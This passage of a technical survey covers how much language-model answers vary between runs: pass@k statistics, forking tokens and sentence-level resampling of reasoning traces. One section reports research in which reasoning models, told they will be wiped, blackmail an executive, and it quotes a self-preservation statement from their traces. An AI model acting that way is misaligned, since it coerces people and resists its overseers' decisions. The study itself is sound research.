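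Question difficulty can also distort the results. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of traces that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the model's real reasoning, reports only a weak association between faithfulness and correct answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) re-examines the collection and finds that the unfaithful labels are concentrated on wrong answers. It concludes that measures of how much an answer depends on its trace largely predict whether the answer is wrong. Researchers comparing settled and unsettled answers should therefore use questions of similar difficulty.

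## How much of success belongs to the problem and how much to the attempt

Published test results more often give pass@1 and pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) than a full list of the model's answers. If every attempt at a given problem had the same outcome, the two rates would be equal, so a gap between them shows that some problems are solved on some attempts and not on others. The size of the gap depends on how the chance of success varies from problem to problem.

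### Four benchmarks with the same score

Let p_i be the chance that one attempt solves problem i. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p_i)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p_i)ᵏ]

where E is the average over the problems in the benchmark. For k = 1, this is the average chance of success, p̄.

A model's pass@1 is 50% on a benchmark where it has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and also on one where it always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. Its pass@10 is 99.9% on the first benchmark, because all ten attempts fail on only about one problem in 1,024, but stays at 50% on the second.

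An attempt at a randomly chosen problem scores 1 or 0, so the variance of its score is p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.25 for both benchmarks. This variance splits exactly into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

Var(p_i) measures how much the chance of success differs between problems. E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is the variance that remains once the problem is known, so it belongs to the attempt. These two parts equal E[p_i²] − p̄² and p̄ − E[p_i²], which add up to the total variance, p̄ − p̄². If every problem has a 50% chance of success, the total is 0.25 and all of it belongs to the attempt. If the model always solves half the problems and always fails the rest, the total is also 0.25, but all of it belongs to the problem.

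Two more benchmarks with a pass@1 of 50% fall between these extremes:

| Chance of success | Problem's part | Attempt's part | pass@2 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every problem | 0 | 0.25 | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 100% on half, 0% on half | 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% on half, 10% on half | 0.16 | 0.09 | 59% | 82.6% | over 99.99% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.083 | 0.167 | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

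In every row, the attempt's part equals pass@2 minus pass@1. This always holds because 1 − E[(1 − p_i)²] − p̄ equals p̄ − E[p_i²]. Anyone who knows both scores can therefore calculate the split without results for individual problems.

Scores at larger k depend on how many problems have a very low chance of success. The attempt's part is larger in the benchmark with evenly spread chances than in the one with chances of 90% and 10%, and the evenly spread benchmark scores higher at k = 10. By k = 100 it scores lower, because some of its problems have a chance of 1% or less.

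Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, divide the problem's part by the total variance to get the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 when every problem has the same chance of success and 1 on an all-or-nothing benchmark. Whenever ρ is above zero and k is at least 2, pass@k is lower than 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ, which is what it would be if every problem had the average chance. Applying that formula to a benchmark's average score therefore overstates pass@k. (The same formula erred on the low side in the journey example, but there it used an estimated chance for a single problem.)

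### Measured splits

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's judge tested the programs. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of p_i, and chance errors in these estimates make the problems seem to differ more than they do. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtracted the variance expected from chance before estimating the problem's part.

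The pooled figures exclude two models because their settings were inconsistent. For the other 14, the median ρ was 0.744, so about 26% of the variance came from the attempt rather than the problem. The attempt's share ranged from about 5% for Qwen-Turbo to about 41% for Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over all 16 models, 79.7% of the problems had the same result in all five attempts.

These shares depend on the set-up. Zhou and colleagues note that the attempt's share shrinks towards zero as the temperature does, and they used a temperature of 0.3, while studies of pass@k commonly use 0.6 to 1.0. Most of the problems were also either easy or nearly impossible for a given model. However, the judge may have inflated the attempt's share, because 7.3% of the runs exceeded its time limit and it can time the same program differently on two submissions.

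*ReasonBENCH* attributes only 1.2% of the variance to repeated runs when it compares reasoning strategies and 0.6% when it compares models. These figures measure how much whole runs differ in score. Luck on individual items mostly cancels out over a run, so the figures leave out most of that luck.

When success depends largely on the problem, repeated attempts add little to an estimate of a model's average score on new problems. Bay and Yearick show that any number of attempts at one problem gives at most as much information as 1/ρ attempts at separate problems. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, that limit is 1.34, so unlimited repetition would have narrowed its confidence interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues could not statistically separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard.

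### Why extra attempts pay off slowly

In 2024, Brown and colleagues reported that as the number of attempts k grows, the negative logarithm of pass@k falls roughly as a power law, akᵇ with a negative exponent b. When pass@k is close to 1, this logarithm nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this is puzzling, because if each attempt at problem i succeeds with probability p_i, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p_i)ᵏ, which falls exponentially and so much faster than a power law.

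They checked this on two existing datasets. One contained attempts by the Pythia models, a family of open language models, at 128 competition maths problems, and the other repeated attempts to make commercial and open models comply with 159 harmful requests. In both, the failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, while for most models the average across them followed a power law.

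On the benchmark with evenly spread chances, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. This average falls more slowly than an exponential, even though each problem's own failure rate falls exponentially. After 99 attempts the model has solved nearly every problem with a chance above a few per cent, so the hardest problems account for almost all of the remaining failures.

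Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent −b if the density of problems near p_i = 0 is proportional to p_i^(b−1). They also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the chances are spread evenly, b = 1. When b is smaller, more problems have chances close to zero and the average falls more slowly.

One exception supports this explanation. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, the rate of successful attacks rose faster than any power law allows. The attacks succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so the data had no tail of requests that almost always failed. But where such a tail does appear, it may partly reflect how researchers choose tests. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that striking patterns such as power laws attract more attention.

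*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had proposed a similar explanation four months earlier. Levi's model draws each problem's chance of failure from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. With suitable parameters, it closely matched Brown and colleagues' curves for several language models on maths and coding tasks. It predicts that the failure rate remaining after k attempts shrinks as k^(−β), where β controls how many very hard problems there are. The typical fitted β was about 0.35, which means that cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes about 720 times as many attempts.

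Levi also fitted the curves by assuming instead that later attempts increasingly repeat earlier ones. This worked about as well for large k, so a pass@k curve alone can't show whether problems differ in difficulty or attempts resemble each other. Results for individual problems can, because if attempts repeated one another, the failure rate on a single problem would fall more slowly than exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it didn't. Bay and Yearick also report almost no dependence between attempts at the same problem.

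A 2026 paper that Levi co-wrote derives the power law in a few lines. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, assume that for small p the density of problems is roughly cp^(α−1), with c and α positive. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ times this density. Substituting z = pk turns (1 − p)ᵏ into (1 − z/k)ᵏ, which approaches e^(−z) as k grows, and moves a factor of k^(−α) outside the integral. The rest is the definition of the gamma function, Γ, so

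1 − pass@k ≈ cΓ(α)k^(−α)

When the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, c and α are both 1 and the formula gives 1/k, which is close to the exact 1/(k + 1). Meir and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.8. They don't give exponents for two stronger models, which solved almost every problem within a few attempts.

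When problems differ in difficulty, a failed attempt is evidence that the problem is hard. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100% across problems, a problem that the model has failed ten times has only a one-in-twelve chance of being solved on the next attempt. If every problem had a 50% chance, the next attempt would still have a 50% chance after ten failures. Meir and colleagues use this to allocate a fixed number of attempts. Repeating each problem until the model solves it wastes most of the attempts on hard problems. Their method, Reset-and-Discard, tries every unsolved problem once, drops the solved ones and starts again. On school maths problems, the smaller of their Llama models solved 81% in the first round, compared with 34% when it spent the same number of attempts one problem at a time. They prove that no other way of allocating independent attempts does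 better on average when the difficulties aren't known in advance.

### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k depends only on whether answers are right, so it doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If the correct journey time is 45 minutes, a model that always answers 50 has a pass@k of zero, and so does a model that gives a different wrong answer every time. The prompt may determine the first model's answer, but it certainly doesn't determine the second's. A pass@k that never rises therefore shows only that repeated attempts don't change whether the answer is correct.

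At large k, the score can also make answers look more varied than they are. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 99%, its answer entropy is only 0.08 bits, but its chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 99.3%.

A high pass@k helps only if the user can recognise the correct attempt. Tests can identify it for code, and an answer key can for a maths benchmark. Without such a check, a system has to choose among its answers. Bay and Yearick call the difference between what it can produce and what it can pick out the identifiability gap. On the problem with a 1% success rate, a majority vote would return the wrong answer.

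Guessing also raises pass@k. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. All of the variance in its score comes from differences between attempts, as it would for a model whose reasoning succeeded one time in four on every question. If a model knows the answers to half of the questions and guesses the rest, its pass@1 is 62.5% and its pass@16 is 99.5%. Guessing can also distort comparisons of pass@k before and after reinforcement learning when the test is multiple-choice. On AIME problems, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, at least one of sixteen blind guesses is right only 1.6% of the time.

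Guessing is hard to rule out when multiple-choice results vary a lot. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they answer using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered all the questions four times, and on 59% of them it was right in some runs and wrong in others. That is far more variation than Zhou and colleagues found in code. But a model guessing among four options would have mixed results on 68% of questions over four runs. Reading the traces, or asking the same questions without the options, would help show how much of the variation comes from reasoning.

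Faulty checks have the same effect as lucky guesses. If 1% of the wrong programs for a problem pass its tests, a model that can't solve the problem will still appear to solve it within 100 attempts 63% of the time.

### Repeated runs of 2026 systems

Many recent tests give a model tools and let it work for hours, which makes repeated attempts expensive. The results are usually success counts from only a few runs, and those runs often differ in more than their random choices.

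The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

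Three successes in ten attempts show that the outcome varies between runs, but ten attempts are too few to estimate pass@k well. A 95% confidence interval for the chance of success runs from about 11% to 60%, so pass@10 could be anywhere from 68% to almost 100%. The rise from 3 to 6 successes doesn't measure variation between attempts by one model, because the two versions of Mythos Preview have different weights. It is also weak evidence of improvement on this task, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

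Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit. The 3 of 10 is therefore its chance of finishing within 100 million tokens. A tighter limit also affected results in AISI's tests of shorter cyber tasks. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed the limit.

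Tools add another source of variation. The output of the commands an agent runs can change from run to run, for example with the timing of a network response. Two runs may then diverge even if the model's random choices are the same, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove that the prompt left the answer undetermined.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of them open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so guessing can't succeed. Five models each made one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

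Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again with larger budgets and varying agent set-ups. Counting all completed attempts, the results were:

| Conjecture | Attempts that resolved it | Cost of each resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Taken at face value, about a third of the variance in these results comes from the attempt and two-thirds from the problem. The attempt's share comes entirely from conjectures 1, 548 and 571, which were resolved four times in total, each time at a cost of more than $300. If only resolutions costing up to $300 counted, Astra would have succeeded in all ten attempts at conjectures 74 and 126 and in none of the 182 attempts at the other 59, and the attempt would account for none of the variance. So the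 split depends on the budget as well as on the model and the problems.

Applying a $300 cut-off afterwards isn't quite the same as setting a real $300 limit, because the agent could check its remaining budget and pace itself. Even the official run departed from its limit, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and Epoch metered the run at another model's rates. Attempts that reached the limit had really cost $545 to $572. Astra disproved conjecture 1 during that run for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) likewise warns that the additional attempts are not a benchmark score. The rise from two resolved conjectures to five therefore doesn't measure the gap between pass@1 and pass@k.

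The repeated successes also show that a model can reach the same result through different reasoning. Adamczewski and Bloom judged, after what they call a superficial examination, that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 used three distinct arguments and that the four proofs of conjecture 126 also used three. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 were essentially the same.

Given the 172 failures, the average chance of success per attempt on those 56 conjectures is below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. On any single conjecture, though, three failures are compatible with a chance of up to 63%. A run of failures by one model also doesn't mean that a conjecture is out of reach for AI. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single release of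 more than 700 proofs by OpenAI.

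## Where in a trace the answers part

Success counts show that attempts at the same problem can end differently, but not where in the trace they diverge. To find out, researchers restart a model from partway through one of its own traces and record which answers it can still reach.

### Cutting a trace and sampling again

Prefix resampling starts from one finished trace:

1. Cut the trace at some point and discard the rest.
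2. Give the model the prompt and the part that remains, and have it continue to a final answer many times, with fresh random choices.
3. Count the final answers.
4. Move the cut one token, sentence or block further along and repeat.

The continuations from a cut are ordinary draws from everything the model could still have written at that point. For the journey question, take an invented trace of four sentences that ended in the wrong answer, 50. With 100 continuations from each cut, the counts might be:

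| Text kept | 45 | 50 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| One sentence | 76 | 16 | 8 |
| Two sentences | 30 | 62 | 8 |
| Three sentences | 12 | 85 | 3 |
| The whole trace | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The second sentence is a forking point, because the odds shift sharply there from the answer 45 to the answer 50. The first sentence had made the correct answer more likely, so the error is probably in the second.

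The counts have sampling error. If an answer's true share is 50%, the standard error of the estimate is 5 points with 100 continuations, 9 with 30, and 12.5 with 16. More continuations reduce the error, but the method already takes a lot of compute. A trace twice as long has twice as many places to cut, and the continuations are also twice as long on average, so the compute grows with the square of the length.

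### Single tokens that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a forking token in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model without special training in reasoning, and prompted it to think step by step on most of their tasks. At every position in the greedy trace for each question, they listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%. They put each of these tokens in turn at that position and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. Analysing one trace took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so they covered only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

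To find abrupt changes, they reduced the answer distribution at each position to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the trace. They then fitted a statistical model that splits the resulting curve into straight segments. The table gives the share of questions for which the model was at least 90% confident of one or more breaks:

| Task | Questions with a change point |
|---|---|
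| CoinFlip (tracking a coin through several flips) | 0% |
| StoryCloze (writing a story towards one of two endings) | 7% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 30% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 43% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% |

These shares are rough because there were so few questions. A 95% confidence interval for MMLU runs from about 27% to 61%, and although none of the 30 CoinFlip questions had a change point, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. In most traces without a change point, the model stayed confident in one answer throughout. On CoinFlip it seemed certain from the first token.

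One HotpotQA question depends on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Over 300 complete runs, GPT-3.5's most common answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. The greedy trace starts by identifying the actress, and Tunney remains the leading answer until token 34. At that token the trace names Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and the distribution of answers collapses to her. If the token is "Robin" instead of "Mia", most continuations reach a different answer. The next step of the greedy trace falsely states that Sara appeared in the film in question, but her name had already determined the answer.

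Bigelow and colleagues estimated the model's confidence at about 40% at the first token of this trace and about 100% at the last. Measuring confidence only at the end would have shown near certainty in a wrong answer. Greedy decoding missed the most probable answer here because "Mia" was the most likely next token, even though more runs ended in Tunney.

Other forks came at less obvious places. In one GSM8K trace about the cost of electricity, the token after the words "weekly consumption" changed the leading answer, which was $3,528 after an opening bracket and $504 after "by". These are 168 and 24 times the correct answer of $21, matching the number of hours in a week and in a day, so the bracket may have affected which unit of time the model multiplied by. In a physics question from MMLU, the probabilities of the final answers hardly changed until the trace stated its result. The first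 digit then had a 54% chance of being "9" and a 29% chance of being "8". The model wrote 9.8 m/s², although the formula in the previous sentence gives 8.9, the correct option.

A token's probability hardly predicted whether it was a change point, and the model gave a high probability to many of the clearest change points.

A second measure from Bigelow and colleagues is harder to accept. They estimated the chance that a run following the greedy trace would finish without sampling a token that greatly changes the answer distribution. The average was between 13% and 33% for every task, including 20% for CoinFlip. Their threshold for a great change corresponds to moving at least 42 percentage points of probability between answers. If 80% of CoinFlip runs sampled such a token, the leading answer could have had at most about 66% of the probability at the start, which conflicts with the model being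 certain from the beginning.

### How many of the jumps are noise

When each point on a curve comes from a small sample, the curve jumps even if the true odds are steady. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the movement comes from small samples. They ran two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 MMLU questions, sampling 200 continuations for each likely next token. They cut the trace at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Llama. The experiment generated 1.77 billion tokens.

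As the number of continuations grew, the curves became smooth almost everywhere, with only a few sharp changes left. The differences between repeated estimates shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected if they are pure sampling error. So most of the small jumps in a plot made from few continuations come from sampling error and aren't evidence that the model is sensitive to each word.

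If the odds barely move between forks, neighbouring cuts measure nearly the same thing and can share samples, so estimates need fewer of them. Bigelow and colleagues first look for the breaks, then average the counts within each segment, giving nearby positions more weight. For Llama, 30 continuations at every fourth token with this smoothing gave estimates about as accurate as 100 without it.

Smoothing helps least near the forks, where accuracy matters most. On the 35 questions with a jump of more than 15 percentage points, it gave no clear benefit there, and on the 21 with a jump of more than 20 points it was slightly worse than the raw counts. Cutting less often also made the estimates less accurate. With 30 continuations, the estimate near a fork assigned about 7% of the probability to the wrong answers with cuts every four tokens and 16% with cuts every 16, at which point the method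 had effectively missed the fork. Both models are small, and the DeepSeek model's continuations stopped after 1,536 tokens, so the smooth curves may not be typical of the long traces that newer systems write.

### Which sentences move the answer

For long traces, resampling from each sentence is more practical than resampling from each token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled traces by the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used in the hint transplant. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition maths problems and chose ten hard problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 continuations from every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens per trace. They analysed only the sentences before the point at which more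 than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

A sentence's importance is how much the final answers change when another sentence replaces it. A resampled sentence often paraphrases the original, which would make the original look unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared the original only with replacements that differed in meaning, as measured by the distance between the two sentences' embeddings.

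A language model sorted the sentences by function. Calculations were the most common type, at 33%, followed by recalled facts at 20%, plans at 16%, and expressions of doubt, including decisions to go back and try again, at 14%. Plans and doubts changed the final answers most, while calculations and recalled facts had less effect.

The older method of forcing an immediate answer after each sentence reverses this ranking. Calculations mattered most by that measure, because the forced answer changes once the model has written down a result. But resampling attributes that effect to an earlier plan if the plan had already made the calculation almost inevitable.

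In one of the ten problems, the task was to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five hexadecimal digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and doesn't need a leading zero. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model planned to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. It then calculated 419,430, found that this takes 19 binary digits, identified the conflict with 20 and eventually explained it. A forced answer at sentence 13 would still have been wrong every time, so the older method misses the step that led to the correct answer.

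The researchers chose these problems because the model's answers varied, so the results can't show how often a single sentence matters in general. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary and note that several sentences may each be enough for the same later step, in which case removing one understates its effect.

### Reasons that don't affect the decision

The same approach can test whether a reason a model writes down affects what it does. Researchers at Anthropic built a scenario in which an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that the company will wipe it at five o'clock that day and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Macar and colleagues gave a version of the scenario to four reasoning models from Alibaba, Nvidia and DeepSeek. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations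 from each sentence.

At first, no type of sentence had a clearly larger effect on the outcome than the others, probably because a model can restate an idea that Macar and colleagues have just removed. They therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove and disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them changed the outcome by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. If the chance of blackmail were 50%, that would shift it by about two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

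Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are closer to justifications than causes, but they don't rule out a role for self-preservation, since it could affect the model without appearing in the text. The emails about the wipe also stay in the prompt during every continuation, so the experiment removes the model's remark about survival but not the facts that prompted it. The experiment also can't show how often the models choose blackmail, because every starting trace ended in it.

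They also compared resampling with editing, using sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as ones that express doubt or mention alternatives. Inserting sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or the same model's other traces, changed the outcome little. Resampling until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning had larger effects, and for some types of sentence blackmail stopped completely. So if a model ignores a mistake that a researcher has put in its trace, its answer was not necessarily settled. It may have ignored the mistake because it was out of place in the trace.

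### Sixteen models, cut every sixteen tokens

To compare models, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues summarized curves like the one in the journey table as numbers. They define three measures directly relevant to where answers diverge.

The effective number of answers is e raised to the answer entropy in nats. It is 1 if every continuation gives the same answer and 2 if the continuations split evenly between two answers. In the journey table it starts at about 2.6, falls to 2.0 after the first sentence, rises to 2.4 after the second and ends at 1. The average over the five cuts is 1.9.

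A dominance switch occurs when the leading answer changes from one cut to the next. The journey trace has one, from 45 to 50.

Commitment time is the earliest point in a trace, as a fraction of its length, from which one answer keeps at least 80% of the probability until the end. In the journey trace, the answer 50 reaches 85% after three of the four sentences, so the commitment time is 0.75. If no answer holds at least 80% until the end, commitment time is undefined.

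The 16 models had 1.5 to 34 billion parameters, and 13 had 9 billion or fewer. They answered questions from GSM8K and SVAMP (both sets of school maths problems), the algebra part of a competition maths set, and ARC, a multiple-choice science test. For each question, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled one trace of at most 600 tokens, cut it every 16 tokens and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. A trace of 240 tokens required 256 continuations.

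Sixteen continuations are too few to tell reliably which answer leads when two have similar shares. If the true shares were 60% and 40% at every cut, the 40% answer would lead or tie in 28% of the samples, and the method would record a switch at about 45% of the steps even though the shares never changed. The measured commitment times are probably also too late. An answer with a true probability of 90% falls below 80% in about 7% of samples of this size, and each time it does, the measured commitment starts again.

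Most of the variance lay within single combinations of model and task, about 66% for the effective number of answers and about 64% for commitment time. Differences between models accounted for about 16% in both cases. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that the measures capture differences between individual traces. But they drew only one trace per question, so the variance within each combination mixes differences between questions with differences between traces on the same question. The average also includes the first cut, which comes before any reasoning and so depends only on the question. Separating question differences from trace differences would take several traces per question, as in the split between problem and attempt for pass@k.

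The most accurate combinations of model and task had fewer effective answers, fewer switches and earlier commitment than average. Those with the shortest traces, about 56 tokens, showed the opposite pattern and were right only 18.6% of the time. A wide spread of answers in these data may therefore often mean that the task was too hard for the model.

### Temperature and instruction tuning

Temperature affects the choice of every token, but it affects the final answer only at forks, where different tokens lead to different answers. Lowering the temperature makes the more likely branch of a fork even more likely. In a trace without forks, changing the temperature changes the wording but not the answer.

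Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured the overall effect of temperature on GSM8K by comparing temperatures of 0.2 and 1 in four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The higher temperature increased the effective number of answers, made the odds change more from cut to cut, and made the models commit to an answer later. It had a smaller effect on the number of switches, and accuracy rose for some models and fell for others. The effects are in the expected directions, but their sizes are uncertain because the comparison covers only four models and one task. Part of the extra change in the odds may be sampling error, which is larger when the answers are more evenly divided.

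Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared six pretrained models with versions tuned to follow instructions, on all four tasks. The tuned versions were more accurate, had fewer effective answers, switched less often and committed earlier. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same ways, but less consistently. Some of the effect of tuning may come from format, because the study counts an output without a readable answer as its own kind of answer. A pretrained model that often fails to finish its reply would therefore appear more divided among answers than it is. The researchers call these comparisons descriptive only.

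The 600-token limit matters most for reasoning models, and the study includes one. The traces in *Thought Anchors* were about seven times as long as the limit.

### Confidence at each step and disagreement between runs

One could look for forks with less compute by reading the model's probabilities from a single trace. In *Uncertainty Under the Curve*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They used the same distilled 14-billion-parameter model as Bogdan and colleagues and ran it 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions to measure answer entropy. Then, at every position in a trace, they added the text that introduces a final answer and recorded the entropy of the next token, which shows how uncertain the model's answer would be if it stopped reasoning there.

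The questions fell into three patterns. When answer entropy was below 0.5 bits, one option took the lead early and kept it. When it was between 0.5 and 1.5 bits, an early favourite often lost its lead to another option later in the trace. Above 1.5 bits, the lead kept changing. (The sizes reported for the three groups add up to 208 questions, not 198, so there is an error somewhere in the count.)

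In the middle group, the model could be confident at nearly every step and still give different answers in different runs. It might strongly favour option A for the first half of a trace and option B for the second, with only brief doubt between them, while another run never leaves A. The average entropy over a trace stays low, so the question looks as stable as one on which all 64 runs agree. Zhu and colleagues did better by summing the entropy over the whole trace. This total had a correlation of 0.60 with answer entropy on GPQA Diamond and 0.82 on AIME problems.

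This also comes closest to testing the prediction that early confidence goes with agreement between runs. It supports the prediction on average, but it uses forced answers throughout the trace rather than a probe's reading before the first token. Early confidence also didn't guarantee accuracy. On 4 of the 60 questions in the most stable group, all 64 answers were wrong.

Sudden changes in token entropy are a more useful guide to where a trace might lead to different answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) resampled from places where next-token entropy jumped and places where it didn't. After a large jump, the number of different final answers was 63% of the number of resamples, about 1.36 times the figure for the other places. That implies about 46% without a jump, so answers also diverge where entropy doesn't jump.

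### What early, late and gradual parting imply

If every cut gives the same answer, as on CoinFlip, the answer may be settled, or the model may calculate it correctly every time.

**Early parting** means that answers vary when the model starts from the prompt but agree when it continues from the same first sentence or two. The strict view that the prompt settles the answer is therefore false here. But most of the trace may only justify an answer already picked by chance, in which case reading it would reveal little about how the model decided. The path view holds only for the opening words. The odds view fits well, with the prompt setting the probability of each answer and the opening drawing one of them.

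A sharp change in the middle of a trace is the best evidence for the path view, provided that the step causing it helps work out the answer. The decision to convert 66666 to decimal helped in this way. The choice of "Mia" over "Robin" looks more like a guess from memory. It came after the trace had begun, but the reasoning after it mostly justified the choice.

When answers split late, their odds stay close to those the prompt set until the answer itself appears, so the earlier text hasn't narrowed the choice. This often happened on LastLetter, where the answer stayed uncertain until the model wrote the final string of letters. A late split means the answer wasn't already settled. It also gives the path view little support, because the steps that look like reasoning don't determine the answer. But a late split can still come from a mistake in a real calculation, as the physics question suggests.

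The third view predicts **gradual parting** when many small choices each shift the odds a little, as in the transplanted traces that began with a hint. *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a sceptical 2026 paper on trace resampling, cites a study by Ballon and colleagues in which commitment to an answer rose steadily with the length of the text kept. But an average over many traces can rise smoothly even if each trace jumps once, at a different place, so only curves for single traces can show that the change was gradual. The single-trace curves in *Forking Fast* combine long stretches of slow drift with occasional sharp forks.

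A fork can decide one run's answer, but continuing from it may be no better than starting again. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from points within a trace with starting again from the prompt, using the same total computation. Only 1 of the 178 cases had a point in the trace that offered something a fresh start couldn't match. That fits the view that the chance of a correct answer depends mainly on the problem. A good step moves one run towards the right answer, but new runs from the same prompt find an equally good route with about as little computation.

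## Whether training narrows the spread

Rerunning a prompt can produce a good line of reasoning only if the model has some chance of generating it, and training changes those chances. Most recent reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks the final answers right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make correct attempts more likely. This raises the average score, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes the model's reasoning and answers less varied.

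### How rewarding correct answers can narrow a model

Suppose a model can write only three traces for a problem: two correct ones, with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and a wrong one, with 60%. Suppose also that training adjusts a separate score for each trace, following the gradient of the average reward. The score of a correct trace then rises at the rate p(1 − s), where p is that trace's probability and s is the model's total chance of success, initially 40%. The score of the more likely correct trace therefore rises three times as fast as the other's at first. By the time the model succeeds 90% of the time, the ratio between their probabilities has grown from 3 to 1 to about 8 to 1.

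That does no harm on this problem, since both traces reach the same answer. The risk is in problems the model rarely solves. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of traces per problem, often eight, and scores each one against the group's average. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight traces fail in 92% of groups. Their scores then all equal the average, so the problem has no effect on the weights. Training on other problems still changes the weights. If it happened to cut the 1% chance to 0.3%, pass@256 on that problem would fall from 92% to 54%, while pass@1 would fall by only 0.7 percentage points.

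### Base models that catch up

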